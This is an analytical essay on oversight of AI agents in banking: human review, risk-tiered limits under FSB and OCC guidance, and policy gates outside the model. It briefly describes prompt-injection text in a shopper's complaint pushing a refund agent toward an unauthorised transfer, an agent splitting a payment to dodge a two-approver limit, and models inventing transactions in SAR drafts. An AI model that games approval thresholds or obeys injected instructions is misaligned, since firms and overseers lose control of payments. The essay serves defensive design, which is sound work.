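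That figure is hard to reconcile with an agent that only prepares the case. Suppose an investigation takes ten hours, six of them spent gathering data. A 98% cut leaves the investigator 12 minutes, so the agent would have to do all of the gathering and nearly all of the four hours of analysis. That may be plenty of time for a false alarm, but in the importer's case it is only enough time to read the timeline and open a few of the sources.

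FIS says investigators will spend the time they save on complex cases. If they do, and many of those are second-level cases, the average investigation will shorten by much less than 98%.

FIS may not regard the first view as permanent. In its May 2026 announcement of the agent, Anthropic's head of financial services, Jonathan Pelosi, said that every decision stays with the investigator, while FIS's chief executive, Stephanie Ferris, said that every bank wants "AI that acts, not just assists". The company's plans extend to credit decisions and customer onboarding.

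### Accurate data and accurate decisions

Incore Bank, a Swiss bank that serves other financial firms and companies, tested a similar arrangement for KYC in a proof of concept completed in August 2026. It worked with the technology services company Kyndryl and with Google, whose Gemini models the agents used. According to Kyndryl (2026), the agents extracted and validated customer information, gathered evidence from internal and outside sources, identified risk factors, calculated and explained a risk score, and created a record for compliance staff. Kyndryl calls this both a "fully automated risk assessment" and "human-governed", which are compatible only if staff examine the score before they rely on it.

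The best-known result is an accuracy of "up to 99%" in extracting data from onboarding documents, which means correctly copying details such as the importer's name, address and directors. PYMNTS applied the figure to KYC checks as a whole in its headline, *Incore Bank’s AI Hits 99% Accuracy on KYC Checks*. But a KYC check ends in a judgment about risk, and Kyndryl's announcement has no figure for how often the agents' risk ratings were right.

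Even for copying, 99% accuracy can leave mistakes in many files. If the figure applies to single fields and a company's file has 50 of them, the chance that all 50 are correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, assuming that errors are independent, so roughly four files in ten would contain at least one mistake. Most mistakes would be trivial, but one might be an extra zero in the expected monthly receipts. An agent can also copy everything perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion, for instance if the director named in the papers is a front for someone else.

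Kyndryl says the system showed potential to reduce onboarding from months to days. Customers presumably take some of that time to send their documents, and reading the documents faster would not shorten that wait. The Paypers notes that wider use would depend on further development.

### How agents draft a SAR narrative

Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, describe in detail how a group of agents can prepare a SAR. They first tried the simple approach of giving raw case data to a language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude 3, and asking for a narrative. The drafts were reasonable in simple cases. In cases with several subjects, overlapping crimes and long payment histories, the models invented transactions and conversations even when the instructions told them to add nothing. Checking and correcting the drafts used up all the time that the models had saved. Those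 models are now well out of date, so the result says little about how often current ones invent things, but it explains why the researchers split the work into steps:

1. A data layer turns the alert, payments and account details into structured summaries.
2. A privacy filter masks names and other sensitive details before the data goes to an outside language model.
3. A crime-typing agent searches for warning signs, and conventional machine-learning models estimate which types of crime fit them. For the importer, structuring should rank high.
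4. A planning agent uses this ranking to decide which of seven specialist agents to start. Each specialist examines one aspect of the case, such as the volume of payments, the countries involved or the customer's locations.
5. An external intelligence agent searches news, sanctions lists and regulators' warnings.
6. A drafting agent combines the findings into a narrative, and the privacy filter restores the masked details.
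7. A compliance validation agent compares the amounts, dates and identities in the draft with the structured data and the specialists' findings. It also checks that the narrative covers what regulators expect, and flags any mismatch.
8. An investigator edits the draft, and a feedback agent records the edits so that later drafts can take account of them.

The seventh step should catch many invented details, because a payment the drafting agent made up has no match in the data. It would probably miss an error from the first step. If the data layer drops two of the importer's eight deposits, the specialists, the drafting agent and the validation agent will all work from six. Only an investigator who goes back to the bank's own records would find the other two. Checking also takes many agents, and McKinsey expects that 30–50% of a bank's network of agents may have to work on quality assurance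 and traceability.

Before deployment, Naik and colleagues compared the system's drafts with narratives written by investigators. They used fixed rules to check facts such as dates and amounts, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge similarity of meaning. They describe the scores as consistently high but do not give them. Then six experienced investigators at a large financial technology company rated drafts on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for time saved. The specialist agents' work scored from 3.50 for analysing financial transactions to 5.00 for spotting unusual locations.

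The paper divides these ratings by five and reports that drafts were 70% complete and saved around 61% of investigators' time. These percentages don't measure completeness or time saved. The investigators rated how much time they thought a draft would save, and the paper reports no timings. Because the lowest possible rating was 1, this method would show a 20% time saving even if all six investigators thought the drafts were useless. The average time-saving rating of 3.06 is barely above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that the investigators found the drafts moderately helpful.

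A timed comparison would have been more informative, because preparation times vary so much. The paper cites a FinCEN estimate that the final stages of preparing a SAR take between 25 and 315 minutes. Amalgamated projects an 80% cut, which would leave between 5 and 63 minutes.

The evaluation also omits the number of drafts, and it had no control group of investigators working without the system. It doesn't report how many invented details the finished drafts contained, so readers can't tell how much the eight steps improved on simple prompting. The researchers also didn't test whether investigators found the remaining errors while editing. This is the most serious omission for the first view, which depends on people catching errors the agents miss. Nie, Liu and Wang (2025) also say in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* that AI-assisted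 SAR drafting still requires human review before submission.

### A legal requirement from July 2027

In the European Union, the first view will soon be law for some KYC decisions. Article 76 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), the main part of its new anti-money-laundering rules, allows banks to adopt decisions that come from automated processes or AI systems on three conditions:

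- The system uses only data that the bank obtained through its customer checks.
- There is "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to raise or lower the level of checks on a customer.
- The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicion report.

The European Union regulation entered into force on 9 July 2024, but banks do not have to meet these conditions until 10 July 2027.

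If the importer applied to a European bank after that date, a person would have to take part in accepting it. A person would also have to take part if an agent proposed stricter checks, since the rule covers raising the level of checks as well as lowering it. The list does not include closing the alert on the eight deposits, issuing refunds, or making ordinary transfers for existing customers. An occasional transaction is one for somebody who has no continuing relationship with the bank.

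Because the article refers to "any decision", rechecking ten KYC decisions out of 200 would probably not be enough. The article does not define "meaningful", so it is less clear how much a person must do in each case. European data protection law uses a similar idea, and the European Data Protection Board expects the person to have the authority and competence to change the outcome, according to the law firm DLA Piper. If supervisors read the new rule in the same way, a clerk who may only click "approve" would not count. It is harder to say whether an experienced analyst would count if they could refuse the importer but spent only 20 seconds on the file.

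Article 77 will also require banks to record each assessment of whether activity is suspicious, including the information they considered, even when they decide not to report it. The American rules do not require this. Under Article 77, a European bank that uses an agent for triage will need a log much like the one FIS advertises.

### Whether the draft has already decided

The main objection to this view is that the person may have little left to decide. By the time an analyst opens the importer's case, the agent has picked a few payments out of hundreds, chosen a period to compare them with and described the deposits as either seasonal trade or possible structuring. FIS said in May that its agent would also bring the highest-risk cases forward for review, so it influences which cases get attention. An analyst can confirm the draft in seconds, but disagreeing with it requires finding the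 missing evidence and defending a different conclusion. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes agreement even more likely.

The European Union's Court of Justice accepted a version of this argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely a person was to repay, and a bank employee then refused the loan. Financier Worldwide's *Automated decisions under the GDPR and the AI Act* explains that the court treated the score itself as a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, an agent's risk rating could be the real KYC decision at a bank whose staff nearly always follow it. The analogy is weaker if the bank runs its own agent, because it can check the log to see how the rating arose. The court was concerned that applicants could not find out how SCHUFA's score arose, because the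 lender did not know either.

People who favour the first view can reply that officers have always decided on files that someone else prepared. The officer who approves the SAR on the importer did not trace the wires. A tired investigator may also leave out as much as an agent. An agent at least uses the same structure and period of analysis in every case and links its claims to their sources. Its designers can also discourage quick approval. Naik and colleagues say they rejected an "approve-and-go" system and meant investigators to refine the drafts.

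Framing is an old problem, but this reply understates how the agent changes it. An agent may leave the same thing out of every similar case, whereas investigators make different mistakes from one another, and an officer learns whose work needs a second look. An investigator who has spent ten hours on the importer can also answer the officer's questions about what is not in the draft. An investigator who has spent 12 minutes probably can't, and then nobody at the bank knows the case well.

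A bank could deal with part of this by having investigators do one case in 20 from scratch, without seeing the agent's draft, and then comparing the two to find out what the agent tends to omit. With the ten-hour investigations above, the average time per case would rise from 12 minutes to about 41, which would still cut investigation time by 93% instead of 98%. If the savings are close to what Amalgamated projects, banks can easily spare the extra time.

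Banks can't as easily afford to have a person review every refund. McKinsey estimates that when an agent performs a customer-service task in banking, human oversight makes up 70–75% of the variable cost and running the model 20–25%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*. McKinsey suggests banks could save money by reviewing samples instead of every output, though it urges caution where regulation applies.

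The refund agent from the earlier example issues 600 refunds an hour, and its errors cost the firm $240 an hour after recoveries. Checking every refund for 30 seconds would occupy five people without a break. If each reviewer costs $50 an hour, the firm would spend $250 an hour on review, which is $10 more than it would save even if the reviewers caught every mistake.

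## Second view: the risk of the action decides how much an agent may do alone

Reviewing every refund costs too much partly because reviewers spend as long on small refunds as on large ones. Suppose that 30 of the 600 refunds an hour average $800 and the other 570 average about $42. The overall average is still $80, and each group accounts for about half the money. If the agent gets 1% wrong and the firm recovers half, it loses about $120 an hour on each group. Checking the 30 large refunds for 30 seconds each takes 15 minutes and costs $12.50. Checking the small ones at the same rate takes nearly five hours of work and costs about $237.50, almost twice the $120 it could save.

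A firm that holds the second view would review the large refunds and let the agent pay the rest. Spending three minutes on each large refund would cost $75 an hour, less than the $120 at stake, and would give the reviewer time to open the order and read the shopper's complaint. Someone who has to approve 120 refunds an hour, nearly all of them correct, has no time for that and may well stop looking closely.

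Waiting for approval also has a downside. If an analyst must confirm the closure of every harmless alert, the furniture importer's alert waits in the same queue while the importer wires more money abroad.

Firms already limit what employees may do alone according to risk. A shop assistant may refund $40 but has to call a manager for $800. In *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, PYMNTS reports that executives at four payments and software companies expect automated systems to take over routine approvals. People would handle payments that are unusually large, unfamiliar or supported by conflicting information. These companies sell payment services or automation, so they have a commercial interest in this forecast, but the division of labour they describe is ordinary.

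### Where to set the limit

Reviewing a refund is worthwhile if the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds the cost of the review. The break-even amount is therefore:

limit = cost of one review ÷ (error rate × share not recovered × share of errors the reviewer catches)

Thirty seconds of a $50-an-hour reviewer's time costs about 42 cents. If the error rate is 1%, half the money is recovered and the reviewer catches every error, review costs more than it saves for amounts below about $83.

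The limit is very sensitive to the agent's error rate and to the share of errors that reviewers catch, so a firm that doesn't know both figures can only guess at it. If the agent's error rate is 0.1%, the limit rises to about $833. If the rate is 1% but the reviewer catches only half the errors, it is about $167.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that nobody knows where the limit is. Both assumptions can fail badly.

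### The Financial Stability Board's menu

International guidance mostly supports the second view, though it leaves firms to choose the limits. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board published a draft of 12 sound practices for financial firms that use AI. The tenth is that human oversight should suit the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. The board listed six common forms:

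- **Human in the loop:** this may suit work where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim.
- **Human on the loop:** the person might step in periodically, or when the system reports low confidence in its answer.
- **AI in the loop:** software helps people with the monitoring and alerts them to problems.
- **Human in command:** people decide how much autonomy a system has and set its guardrails. The board had highly autonomous systems such as agents in mind.
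- **Kill switch:** staff can stop the system, or return its work to people in stages.
- **Contestability:** a customer can appeal against the result.

A firm can combine several of these. For example, its agent might pay small refunds with a human on the loop, while staff can switch it off and shoppers can appeal if it refuses a refund.

The draft was more specific about agents. It suggested that firms define which actions are prohibited and which need a person's approval, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the agent's original task. Transactions above a certain value might need approval from one or two people, especially if they involve customers' money. Firms could also restrict agents' direct access to payment systems so that a person has to execute the payment, and they could keep an audit trail of what each agent did.

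If that restriction on access applied to every payment, it would amount to the first view, since a person would have to execute all 600 refunds an hour. The draft could include both approaches because it offered a range of practices for firms to choose from. The board expected more robust practices from large, complex firms and in critical functions, and let smaller firms adapt them or use only the relevant ones.

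The draft also allowed the form of oversight to change over time, triggered by, for example, a performance measure. A firm might start by having a person approve every refund an agent proposes, let the agent pay small refunds alone after two good months, and withdraw that permission if a weekly sample shows an error rate above 1%. This seems better than a permanent limit, because the firm can base what the agent may do alone on its record with real refunds.

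The final report, published on 15 October 2026, added risk-based triggers for human approval. It also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms adapt their personnel procedures and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison had some use, since a firm gives both employees and agents a defined job and a spending limit, but an agent can't be held to account for a bad decision as an employee can.

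### The American framework for bank examiners

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) ranks AI uses by risk in more detail. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, introduces a framework for OCC examiners, the staff who inspect banks. "Super intelligence" is the American government's new term for AI, and it covers quite simple systems as well as advanced ones.

The OCC starts from the principle that controls could become more intensive as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. The sophistication of the technology matters less, so a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

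Under this principle, the OCC groups 16 components into six pillars. Purpose covers what an agent may do, and risk covers the consequences if its output or action is wrong. Control covers ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions, including human approval, data governance and cybersecurity. Oversight covers who monitors the agent and who answers for it. Under resilience, examiners consider whether the bank can contain and repair a failure while continuing to operate. Assurance covers the evidence, such as tests and audits, that the controls still work.

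Purpose has the most direct bearing on autonomy. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that a bank may state an agent's boundaries in testable terms and separate what the agent can do alone from what needs approval. For example, "handles refunds" is too vague to test, but "pays refunds of up to $80 to the original card, and never more than the order cost" can be tested. In the law firm's own, stricter example, a customer-service agent may answer account questions and book appointments but may not waive fees or issue refunds.

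According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), examiners may treat an agent's activity outside its approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. For example, if a refund agent sends a supplier $40 that a shop really did owe, the payment is correct, but it shows that the agent can make transfers other than refunds.

To rank a use of AI, examiners may consider seven factors, which Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists as the consequences of the decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. Provenance includes whether the bank built the system or bought it. The OCC illustrates the result with four tiers, which Crowell & Moring reproduce and which appear here slightly shortened:

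| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | Acts directly, with some or full autonomy; hard or impossible to reverse; high impact | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds |
| 2. High | Acts directly or carries great weight in a decision; human on the loop; moderate to high impact | AML alert disposition; AI-assisted underwriting; messages to customers that an agent initiates |
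| 3. Moderate | Supports decisions, with a mandatory human in the loop; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; research with an agent's help |
| 4. Low | No direct action and no customer or financial data; fully under human control | Internal productivity tools; general questions from employees |

An action's tier depends partly on the oversight it already has, so the tier doesn't settle how much oversight the action needs. An agent that closes AML alerts while a person watches fits tier 2. If the bank adds an analyst who must approve each closure, the same agent starts to look like tier 3, and the bank might conclude it needs fewer controls. That would be reasonable if the analyst really examines the cases, but Crowell & Moring warn against relying on a human role that amounts to "a nominal click". A bank can avoid this circularity by first ranking the action as if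 nobody were checking it, then deciding what checks to add.

Ranking AML alert disposition below payments is also debatable. An autonomous payment agent can lose more money in a morning, but a wrongly closed alert may go unnoticed for years, and reopening it doesn't bring back money that has left the country. There is a good case for putting an agent that closes alerts alone in tier 1, based on detection time and reversibility.

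The OCC sets no scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). Two examiners could therefore weigh the seven factors differently and put the same agent in different tiers. Some banks may like this flexibility, but it makes examinations harder to prepare for.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that the amount of human involvement may also depend on the volume of work. High volume is a reason for less involvement because it makes approving each action more expensive, but also a reason for more because a repeated mistake can do more damage before anyone notices.

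Banks can limit that damage without approving each action. The National Law Review reports that the OCC's suggestions include rate limits and circuit breakers. A rate limit caps how often an agent can act, such as 700 refunds an hour for an agent that normally makes 600. A circuit breaker stops the agent when something unusual happens, such as refunds to one shop's customers suddenly tripling. These controls help because an agent can make bad payments while every technical indicator looks normal.

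### Britain, Singapore and American brokers

Other regulators have taken a similar approach. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which firms would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it, and apply controls in proportion. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended. It suggested that firms consider where to place a human in the loop, how to track agents' actions and how to restrict them. Neither regulator set an amount above which a person must approve a payment.

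In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice and a plan for firms to report AI failures and near misses. These reports could help firms set limits on what an agent may do alone. A single firm sees few serious failures, so it has little evidence about how rare they are. Near misses, such as a $9,000 refund that a reviewer stopped, are more common and cost nothing.

### A scale for five kinds of action

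The table below applies the second view to the actions discussed so far. Its limits are only illustrative, and no regulator has proposed them.

| Action | Agent acts alone | One person approves first | Two people approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Up to $80, to the card that paid | Over $80 and up to $1,000 | Over $1,000, or to a different card |
| Transfer | Up to $40, to a payee the customer has already approved | Over $40 and up to $10,000, or any smaller sum to a new payee | Over $10,000 |
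| Ledger write | Entry that matches a line on the bank statement | Entry with no matching line; reversal of an earlier entry | Change to a past month's records; entries in bulk |
| KYC disposition | Escalate the case to an analyst | Accept, refuse or restrict an ordinary customer | Accept a high-risk customer; exit a customer |
| SAR | Gather evidence and draft the narrative | Close an alert | File a report, or decide against one after an investigation |

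The $80 limit is the break-even amount, rounded down. The limit for transfers is half that because the firm may recover nothing from a wrong one. With no recovery and the other figures unchanged, the formula gives about $42. Whether an agent may post a ledger entry alone depends on the evidence for the entry, not its size. An entry that matches the bank statement is supported by a record the agent didn't write, while a reversal may hide an earlier mistake.

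Some actions belong outside the table because an agent should never take them. Telling a customer about a SAR is one, since nothing can undo it. An agent also shouldn't be able to raise its own limits.

Under this scale, the agent could pay the $40 refund on order 17 by itself, but one person would have to approve the $500 transfer to the supplier. An analyst would have to open the importer's account, and an investigator and the reporting officer would both have to agree to file the SAR. The first and second views therefore differ little on KYC and SARs. In practice, they differ mainly on refunds, small transfers, routine ledger entries and the closing of AML alerts, where volumes are high.

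### Where a threshold fails

A limit on each refund does little to stop a small mistake that the agent repeats. If the agent misreads one shop's returns policy and wrongly pays 50 refunds an hour at $40 each, the firm will have paid out $16,000 after eight hours, and no reviewer will have seen any of those refunds. On the same day, two people may have carefully examined one correct refund of $1,100.

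A cap on each day's total refunds would help. If the shop normally refunds $600 a day, the firm could require approval once the day's refunds reach $1,200. The agent would then make at most 30 of the wrong payments before a person looked. But the cap would also hold up refunds at a shop handling a product recall, so someone has to be available to raise it quickly. And an agent that wrongly pays two extra refunds a day at each of 1,000 shops would stay below every shop's cap. To find that error, the firm would have to check a random sample of small refunds.

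People can also split a payment to stay under a limit. A shopper who wants $900 that the firm doesn't owe can make 12 claims of $75. The importer did this with its cash, and banks have dealt with it for decades by adding up related transactions. An agent might split payments on its own. If it is told to pay a supplier $12,000 and a single payment above $10,000 needs two people's approval, it can propose two payments of $6,000. Each needs only one approver, who may be the same person both times, and the agent breaks no rule as written.

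Adding up payments by card or payee over a week would catch the simple versions. Payments to several people who are secretly working together are harder to catch, because the firm has to know they are connected. The total also has to cover all of the firm's agents. If each agent keeps its own count, four agents with a weekly limit of $1,000 per payee could send the same payee $4,000.

KYC decisions are harder still because they have no dollar amount to judge the risk by. A firm could use other signs of risk, such as the customer's country, ownership structure or expected monthly receipts, and let the agent accept customers who look safe. In the table a person approves every acceptance, but a bank with thousands of applications a week would be tempted to relax this. The agent gathers most of these signs itself, so if it overlooks a sanctioned owner, the file looks low-risk and skips the review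 that might have caught the mistake.

Triggers that rely on an agent's reported confidence have the same weakness, since an agent can be confident and wrong. Refund limits are safer because the amount and the order price come from the payment and order systems. A useful rule is to base an agent's freedom on facts it did not produce. KYC has few such facts, though a company's age and country of registration would qualify if the bank took them directly from the official register.

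Some of the most consequential actions look like maintenance. TD Bank's monitoring software excluded certain types of payment. Changing a setting like that moves no money and affects no particular customer, but it can prevent thousands of alerts. The OCC partly addresses this problem in its examples, which put code assistance for changes to internal code or data access in tier 2 and general code assistance in tier 4. A bank that ranks actions only by the money they move would probably put both at the bottom.

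An agent's position on the scale can also become outdated. Steptoe points out that a change in an agent's permissions can alter its risk even if the model stays the same. Suppose a bank approves an agent to summarise alerts, then lets it sort them by urgency, and later stops reviewing the least urgent group. Each change seems minor, but the agent is now in effect closing alerts, although the bank approved it only to summarise them.

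### Who should set the limits

Large financial firms want to make these choices themselves. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks and other capital-markets firms, responded to the Financial Stability Board's draft by asking the board to keep its approach proportionate, technology-neutral and based on principles (GFMA, 2026). It opposed turning the sound practices and case studies into prescriptive rules. It also welcomed the board's recognition that failing to adopt AI can create risks.

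A single legal limit would be too strict for some firms and too loose for others, because the break-even limit for a refund was $83 with one error rate and $833 with another. The legal limit would also go out of date as agents improved. If the law required approval above $500, some firms would treat everything below $500 as safe, although a repeated $40 error can cost far more.

Regulators reply that they haven't written such rules. The Financial Stability Board said its draft was not meant to create an international standard or prescribe an approach. The OCC likewise says its framework creates no expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves. Mayer Brown notes that the language is permissive and often describes what a bank "may"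 or "could" do.

Guidance can still harden in practice. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that the board's practices are likely to influence supervisors and suggests that firms compare their own governance with them. A bank that knows what its examiner will be reading has an obvious reason to read it too. (Law firms also have a reason to tell banks that a voluntary document deserves their attention.)

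A US rule that took effect two days before the OCC published its framework limits when the OCC can formally demand that a bank fix a problem. Crowell & Moring explain that the OCC can issue such a demand, called a "matter requiring attention", only for an actual violation of banking law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for financial risk, so departing from the framework is not enough. But if an agent wrongly dismisses alerts and the bank fails to file SARs as a result, the bank may have violated the Bank Secrecy Act, whatever tier it had chosen.

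The argument for leaving limits to firms is weakest where other people bear the harm, because the break-even formula counts only the firm's own losses. The formula works tolerably well for an overpaid refund, where the firm loses the money, but badly for a small business wrongly refused by a KYC agent or an innocent person reported in a SAR, because the bank doesn't bear most of their loss. A bank that sets limits by its own losses will give agents too much freedom in those cases, even if it measures everything correctly. This is a reason to have binding rules for some actions and not others. The European Union's new rules roughly follow this approach by requiring human intervention when a bank accepts or refuses a customer but not when it pays a refund.

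## Third view: fixed rules outside the model authorise every action

Under the third view, an agent can only request a payment, however small, and the payment system carries it out only if the request passes the fixed rules in a policy gate. A firm that sets limits by risk, by contrast, lets its agent pay a $40 refund alone because a mistake would cost little.

### The case for keeping authority out of the model

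GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board about its June draft, argues for this view in detail. GOLDAi has a prototype of such a system, and its founder, Malka Sprung, has a patent application pending, so the company would gain if regulators agreed.

A bank normally gives particular people the power to release payments. If it connects an agent to its payment system, the model can release them too, even if nobody decided that it should. GOLDAi calls this the migration of institutional authority into model behaviour. Tests and monitoring can show that the model usually behaves well, but they leave it with the power to pay. A second AI system that watches the first makes a bad payment less likely but doesn't settle who authorised it.

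GOLDAi therefore wants to separate the proposal from the decision. The model interprets the customer's message and proposes an action, the institution determines whether its rules permit that action, and other systems execute only what the institution has authorised. In a working paper attached to the response, Sprung writes that this determination is different in kind from a confident recommendation. An agent that is 99% sure a shopper should get $40 has still only made a recommendation. The determination depends on the firm's rules and on recorded facts, such as what the shopper paid.

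Each determination leaves a record of who asked, under what authority, which facts and which version of the rules applied, what the outcome was and whether a person intervened. A reviewer can run the same facts through the same version and get the same answer, which is not guaranteed with a language model. The record also makes faulty rules easier to repair. If version 12 of a firm's rules accidentally allows refunds on orders the shopper never paid for, the firm can search its records for every such refund and run last month's requests through version 13 before it goes live.

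Under this view, people mostly write the rules and handle the cases that the rules refer to them. GOLDAi argues that people are more effective at these tasks than at reviewing a stream of outputs in real time. Sprung also accepts that a person's decision can itself authorise an action, provided the person has the authority, sees the relevant evidence, follows a set process and leaves a record.

GOLDAi's main practical example comes from the board's own draft. At one bank, an agent proposes new rules for detecting fraud, and the bank's fraud analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. One approval can then cover thousands of payments, which takes far less work than approving every payment. But the example shows people reviewing an agent's rules, so it's weak evidence of how well fixed rules would control an agent that pays refunds.

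Andrew Devin, an independent practitioner in AI governance, supports part of the argument in *Response To the Financial Stability Board Consultation On Sound Practices* (2026). Devin wants firms to verify an AI output before they rely on it for a material decision, using evidence or controls sufficiently independent of the system that produced it, and to be able to reconstruct later why they relied on it. A policy gate could meet both conditions, but Devin doesn't ask regulators to require one, or any other particular design. For large numbers of small decisions, Devin would accept evidence about the control system as a whole, such as its rules, its handling of exceptions and a sample of cases.

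### A refund's route through a policy gate

Suppose a shopper returns a lamp from order 17 and the agent proposes a $40 refund. In this design only the gate holds the credentials for the payment system. If the agent had them too, it could go round the gate and the rules would protect nothing. A typical route might look like this:

1. The gate identifies the agent from the agent's own credential and checks that it may request refunds.
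2. It checks the format of the request, which must contain one order number, one positive amount, a currency and a reason from a fixed list.
3. It fetches order 17 from the order system and confirms that the shopper paid at least $40 that the firm has not yet refunded. It takes the card details from the payment record, so the agent can't substitute a different card.
4. It compares the amount with the refund limit and counts how many refunds the agent has requested in the past hour.
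5. It looks up the request's idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the agent retries, to see whether the firm has already paid.
6. It checks for a sanctions match, a fraud investigation or a court order that would stop the payment.
7. It allows the refund, blocks it or escalates it to a person.
8. An allowed refund stays pending for an hour before the payment system sends the money.
9. The gate logs the request, the facts it used, the version of the rules and the result.

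Some of these checks can be inconclusive. A name that resembles one on a sanctions list may belong to someone else, so the gate should escalate a partial match. If the order system is down, the gate can't complete step 3 and should hold the refund until the system is back. A gate that allows whatever it can't check would fail when other things are also going wrong.

The pending hour gives staff time to find a repeated mistake. If an agent handles 600 refunds an hour and staff notice after 20 minutes that it is misreading a shop's returns policy, all 200 or so refunds are still pending, and staff can cancel the wrong ones before any money leaves. The delay helps only if someone is watching, and it doesn't suit payments that must arrive within seconds. The gate should also repeat step 6 when the hour is up, in case a court has frozen the money in the meantime.

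A firm also needs a stop switch that works outside the agent. The switch should withdraw the agent's permission at the gate and freeze any pending actions. Otherwise, the payment system could keep sending refunds after staff think they have stopped them. Telling the model to stop isn't enough, because it may misread the message and other copies of the agent may keep running.

### Giving an agent only the access it needs

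The first step relies on least privilege, the principle that each person or program gets only the access its task requires. The refund agent can read orders and request refunds, but it can't make transfers or open KYC files. An agent that investigates the importer's AML alert can read the importer's payments but can't message the importer, so it can't reveal a SAR to it. The agent's access can expire when the bank closes the alert.

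Least privilege limits what a prompt injection can achieve. Hidden text in a shopper's complaint may persuade the refund agent to attempt a $5,000 transfer, but the gate will reject the request because this agent isn't allowed to make transfers. Least privilege can't stop the agent from misusing the access it has, so the text could still persuade it to request a $40 refund that the shopper isn't owed.

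Several agents can also do together what none of them can do alone. Suppose one agent reads invoices and adds new payees to a list, while another pays any payee on it. Neither can both choose a recipient and send money, but a fake invoice that fools the first will lead the second to pay a criminal. The paying agent's gate receives a valid request to pay an approved payee. To stop the payment, the firm would need a rule on how payees get onto the list, such as a call to the supplier on a number that it already had. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, describes 12 ways an attack on one part of a system can do harm in another while bypassing that part's own defences. It treats some of the 12 as more speculative because fewer published cases or experiments support them directly.

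### How a retry can avoid paying twice

Step 5 deals with lost confirmations, a common problem in payment software. The gate sends the $40 refund and the payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation comes back. The agent can't tell whether the shopper has the money. If it gives up, the shopper may get nothing, and if it tries again, the shopper may get $80.

An idempotency key is a unique label for one intended payment, such as "order 17, return 1". (An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.) The payment system stores the key with the result. When another request arrives with the same key, the system returns the stored result instead of paying again, so the agent can retry a $40 refund ten times and the shopper still gets only $40.

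The protection depends on how the firm creates the key. If the model invents a new one for each attempt, every retry looks like a new refund, so ordinary software should build the key from the record of the return. A key made from the order number alone would block the second refund when a shopper sends back two items from the same order in different weeks. If the key included the time of the request, a retry a minute later would pay the same refund again.

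The system also has to store the key before it pays, or it could pay twice when two copies of a request arrive together. If a second request has the same key but a different amount, the gate should block it and alert someone, since at least one of the amounts is probably wrong.

Deloitte expects a double payment when two agents each treat the same refund as their task. Idempotency keys would prevent this as long as both agents refer to the same return. If one mistakenly records a second return, the key will be different and the firm will pay twice, unless a cap on refunds at the order's price blocks the second payment.

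### Refunds, ledger entries and KYC files at the gate

A shopper returns a kettle that cost $48, and the agent requests a refund of $480. It may have misplaced the decimal point, or the shopper may have talked it into paying compensation. The gate looks up the original $48 charge and blocks the request. Under the scale in the previous section, a $480 refund would have gone to a person, who might have approved it. A gate that compared the outgoing total with the interest due would also have stopped Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders, which three people approved.

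The same rule allows a $48 refund for a kettle that the shopper never sent back. The firm could also require a warehouse scan showing that the kettle arrived. But if the shopper says the kettle was broken and sends a photograph, a person or a model has to judge whether the claim is true.

Ledger entries have a similar limit. Suppose shop A sold order 17, and an agent posts the entry for the $40 refund:

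| Proposed entry | Gate that checks only the balance | Gate that also checks the order |
|---|---|---|
| Debit shop A $40, credit cash $400 | Block | Block |
| Debit shop B $40, credit cash $40 | Allow | Block |
| Debit shop A $40, credit cash $40 | Allow | Allow |

The better gate catches the entry against shop B because the order system has a separate record of who sold order 17.

Often there is no such record. If an agent books a $1,200 repair of the firm's card terminals as new equipment, the debits equal the credits and the amount matches the invoice. But the entry records an expense as an asset and overstates this year's profit. Telling a repair from an improvement requires reading the invoice and applying an accounting standard, which is the kind of work the firm wanted the agent to do.

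The gate has a list of documents required for the importer's KYC file. If the document showing who owns the company is missing, the gate blocks the acceptance. It can also reject an expired passport or a company number that isn't in the official register.

Now suppose the file is complete, and the owner says the $2 million she put into the business came from savings. Her employment record shows ten years as a shop assistant on $30,000 a year, which comes to $300,000 before tax and rent. The source-of-wealth box has an answer and an attached document, so the gate allows the agent to accept the customer. Most analysts would see the problem at once, and a good language model probably would too.

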